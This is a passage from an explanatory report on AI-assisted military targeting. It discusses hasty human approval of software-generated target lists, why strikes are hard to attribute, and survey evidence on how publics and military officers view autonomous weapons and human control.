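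Hasty human approval has probably done more damage so far than drones that choose their own targets. The reports of such drones involve small groups and tests, while Lavender reportedly marked tens of thousands of people. Yet an air force that bombs from a software-generated list would generally fall outside the definition that diplomats agreed in Geneva in September 2026. The people involved in a drone's mistake can each blame someone else, but a hasty approval leaves an officer's name on the file, and the superiors who set the pace may escape attention.

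The two can also occur in the same attack. Software could propose an area where enemy vehicles are likely to be, an officer could approve it in seconds, and a munition could then select which vehicle to strike. The official account would truthfully include human approval.

### Why outsiders often cannot tell

A crater does not show whether a person or software chose the target, and a photograph of a Kargu-2 or a Bumblebee does not show which mode the crew used. A successful attack usually destroys the drone's computer. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did because some drones failed to explode and their memory was not encrypted, and a careful army could correct both problems. A drone with no transmitter sends no data back, so its own side may have no record of what its sensors detected in its last minutes.

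Decision-support software could easily record when an officer opened a file, what was on the screen and what the officer did next. Any such logs are on classified networks. Armies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since an enemy who knew how the software picks targets could avoid or deceive it. But secrecy also protects officers who approved targets too quickly, and outsiders can't tell which purpose it serves.

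Public statements don't fill the gap, because almost everyone who makes them has a motive to slant them. Developers want to seem advanced. In the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*, Azhnyuk, a Ukrainian developer, talks of thousands of autonomous interceptor systems by the end of 2026, while the deputy defence minister says only that Ukraine has "partly implemented" such autonomy in some devices. Armies tend to stress human control, and their enemies tend to accuse them of having none.

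| Claim | Best source so far | Record that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A Kargu-2 chose its own targets in Libya | Official report, with no evidence about the mode | Mission settings and control-link log |
| Ukrainian drones killed soldiers unaided in 2024 | One named industry figure | Mission files, and video from another drone |
| Russian drones chose targets in Zaporizhzhia | Physical evidence that Ukraine interpreted | Independent examination of the code |
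| Officers gave Lavender's targets about 20 seconds | Several anonymous witnesses | Times of opening and approving each file |
| Americans approved targets in Iran too fast to judge | Opinion of outside experts | The same times, with staffing and refusals |

Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than in whether a person or a machine decides. An army that never compares its strikes with their results cannot know its error rate, so its assurances about human control are also guesses. Some of the missing figures would help an enemy very little. Without naming any targets, a military could publish how many of the software's proposals its officers reviewed last month, the median time they took and the share they refused. A long median time would not prove that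 the officers had judged well, but a median of 20 seconds with a refusal rate near zero would be hard to describe as control.

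## What surveys show about the views of soldiers and the public

Whether governments can remove people from decisions to attack depends partly on what soldiers and voters will accept. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of the public in nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned 1,000 adults online in each country from 28 January to 2 March 2026. The attack on Iran began two days before the survey closed, so most of the answers probably reflect opinion before that war.

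### Six uses of AI in nine countries

Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that automatically detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". The researchers intended each group to run from least to most automated.

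In every country, people rated the lethal uses lower on average than the non-lethal ones, and gave the autonomous defence system the lowest rating. The last column of the table shows how strongly they agreed, also on a scale from 1 to 7, that using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable.

| Country | AI identifies air-strike targets | AI suggests attacks in combat | AI defence system destroys enemy units alone | Lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable |
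|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.36 |
| Spain | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 5.71 |
| Italy | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 5.73 |
| France | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Finland | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 5.43 |
| Germany | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 5.65 |
| United States | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 5.15 |
| United Kingdom | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 5.52 |

Having AI carry out attacks rather than suggest them lowered the average rating by about 0.4 points, with drops ranging from 0.2 in Taiwan to 0.65 in Germany. The autonomous system's average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. People clearly care about the human role, but on average they did not reject a system without it.

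These ratings don't isolate the effect of removing the person, because the descriptions differ in other ways. Only the autonomous system is described as defensive, and the descriptions of the other two lethal uses don't make clear who approves an attack. A cleaner test would keep the weapon the same and change only what its operator does.

The averages may also slightly overstate public support. Respondents could answer "cannot assess", and the share who did so for all six uses ranged from 6.6% in China to 28.5% in France. People with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to do this, so the averages omit some likely opponents.

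People's views of AI in general were the best predictor of their support for its military use. Among people who gave similar answers to the other questions, each extra point on the seven-point scale of AI's benefits to society went with 0.45 points more support across the six uses, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of hawkishness, meaning readiness to accept military force. The questions about benefits covered matters such as economic growth and government planning, not weapons. Public support for military AI could therefore rise because people like civilian products such as chatbots, without any new evidence about how a munition chooses its targets.

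Moral opposition to lethal autonomy made almost no difference to support for the six uses taken together, but opposition one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.17 points lower for the autonomous system alone. Perceived benefits one standard deviation higher went with a rating 0.74 points higher.

Jungherr and colleagues were surprised to find that people who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more supportive of its military use. They suggest that people who think a technology is dangerous may want their own country to have it before its rivals do. Another possible explanation is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which would also help explain why confidence in international rules went with support for military AI. The survey was taken at a single point in time, so it can't show which explanation is right.

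### "Lethal autonomous weapons" and "defence systems"

The table shows that people in Spain agreed fairly strongly that lethal autonomous weapons are unacceptable (5.71), but also rated the autonomous defence system as fairly appropriate (4.87). In China both averages were 4.98. If people had treated the weapons and the defence system as the same thing, someone who answered 6 to one question would have answered about 2 to the other, and the averages would add up to about 8, but in every country they add up to more than 9.

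Wording probably explains much of this. "Defence" sounds protective, "enemy units" could mean empty vehicles, and the description of the system leaves out the word "lethal". But the answers may still be consistent, since a person can object to a drone that hunts people and accept a gun that protects a base.

Earlier polls used the harsher description. In 2018 Ipsos asked people in 26 countries about lethal autonomous weapons that, unlike the drones of the time, would select and attack targets without human intervention. According to *Six in Ten (61%) Respondents Across 26 Countries Oppose the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, 61% were opposed and 22% in favour. In China, 60% were opposed. A campaigner quoted by Human Rights Watch (2019) took the poll as a sign that the public expected governments to keep human control over force. The two surveys used different questions and scales,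 so they don't show that Chinese opinion has since reversed.

Horowitz had already argued on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2016) that such polls mix people's views on autonomy with their views on weapons in general, since someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones. He added that many people have no settled opinion on the subject. In his own experiments, reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016), Americans became more supportive of autonomous weapons when they read that other countries were developing them or that they would protect soldiers.

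A Gallup survey of 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 found a similar shift. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 48% opposed developing autonomous weapons that use AI and 39% supported it. When Gallup asked them to suppose that other countries developed such weapons first, 53% supported developing them and 32% were opposed. The share who strongly supported it roughly doubled to 25%, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025).

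A few months later, CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, gave 1,202 Americans a briefing and arguments from both sides. Afterwards, 74% wanted their country to work for a treaty banning the development of lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. In 2024, the figure was 81%. This is compatible with Gallup's result, because a treaty would also bind rivals. Many Americans may want nobody to have these weapons, but want their own country to have them if others do. In November 2026, the US government still opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

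Learning about the risk of mistakes also changes people's opinions. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, describes an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied what people read about targeting risks and about the enemy. Peace Research Center Prague's summary, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to the information about risk, but whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference. In an earlier experiment by three of the same researchers, Americans' approval fell most when they learned that a weapon might misidentify its target. Some of the opposition may therefore fade if the weapons become more accurate, although people who object on principle would have no reason to change their minds.

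### What officers trust

Officers know more about weapons than most voters, and may one day have to answer for what an autonomous weapon hits. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most had served for decades, and the armed forces choose their generals and admirals from this group.

Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally strong enemy. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the technology, including its purpose, its precision, how much humans controlled it and how many civilians it killed. This method, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters while the others vary. The officers rated their trust in each technology on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0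 to 1.

The officers' trust averaged 0.59 for fully autonomous technology and 0.68 when people and the machine shared control, with manually operated technology in between. Their trust therefore did not always rise with the degree of human control. They were especially wary of full autonomy in strikes. Even so, 0.59 is slightly on the trusting side of the scale. As in the nine-country survey, the option with no human control came last, but respondents did not reject it outright.

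Civilian deaths affected the officers' trust more than the level of human control did. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the most civilians than when it killed two or fewer, and differed by 0.09 between full autonomy and shared control. One officer's comment suggests that the range of deaths Lushenko chose ran into the thousands. A narrower range would probably have reduced the gap between the two effects.

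International regulation raised officers' trust by 0.09 compared with no regulation, and full autonomy lowered it by the same amount. Lushenko cites earlier research in which regulation made no difference to public support. Officers may care more about regulation than the public does because clear rules help protect them if something goes wrong.

One officer wrote that for strike systems with no human to hold accountable, "I want to see precision above 95 percent accuracy". That may not be a demanding standard, because in the earlier example of a drone survey, software with 95% accuracy still raised about five false alarms for every correct one. Unless someone explains what the percentage measures, an officer who asks for high accuracy could still approve a weapon that mostly picks the wrong targets.

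The officers also differed from the public on rivals. Whether China, Russia or an American ally had adopted the same technology did not significantly affect their trust in it. But Gallup asked whether the United States should develop such weapons, while Lushenko asked whether officers trusted them. Someone can think the United States needs a weapon because a rival has one, without believing that either works well.

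Members of the armed forces can also approve of military tools they distrust. In *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), Lushenko argued that this is a serious problem among officers. It might be for an army that wants officers to use what it buys, but a wary officer may be safer than a trusting one for the people near a target, if the officer has the time and authority to act on those doubts.

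There is less evidence about the troops who would fight beside these machines. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider in which military personnel preferred crewed aircraft to drones when ground troops were under fire. This suggests soldiers may want a human in the cockpit most when lives on their own side are at risk. But the study is seven years old and concerned remotely piloted drones, so it reflects preferences about where the pilot sits more than about who selects the target.

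### What people mean by a human decision

Majorities are largest when pollsters ask directly about human control. In Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* of February 2026, 79% of Americans said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force, with Republicans and Democrats equally in favour. In a poll from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, reported in Rocco's *New Poll*, 75% agreed that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI.

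Neither question mentions the drawbacks of human involvement, such as that a ship's crew might have two seconds to stop a missile, or that jamming might cut the link to a drone. Someone who wants a human to make every final decision may or may not make an exception for a Phalanx gun after hearing how it works. Most people have probably never considered the case. In the Gallup survey, between 20% and 32% said they did not know how AI would affect military tasks, depending on the task.

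Taken literally, Morning Consult's statement would require a human to approve each attack. The Israeli officers who reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets would meet that standard, because they made the final decision. The 79% probably did not have this in mind. The second poll's "meaningful human judgment" is closer to informed judgment, but respondents had to decide for themselves what "meaningful" means, which specialists have been arguing about since 2013.

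These surveys also leave out the people with the most experience of such weapons. Jungherr and colleagues did not survey people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel or South Korea. Lushenko acknowledges that his officers answered without the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis. Officers who distrust autonomous fire in a classroom may gladly switch it on when missiles are approaching, and a public that now accepts it may turn against it if an autonomous weapon shoots down an airliner.

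In the same February poll, 75% said that AI was not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight. They may be right about the AI, but the poll did not measure how many of its mistakes a person would catch. Respondents might have been less reassured by human oversight if they had known that almost all the pilots in one simulator shut down a healthy engine because of a single false message.
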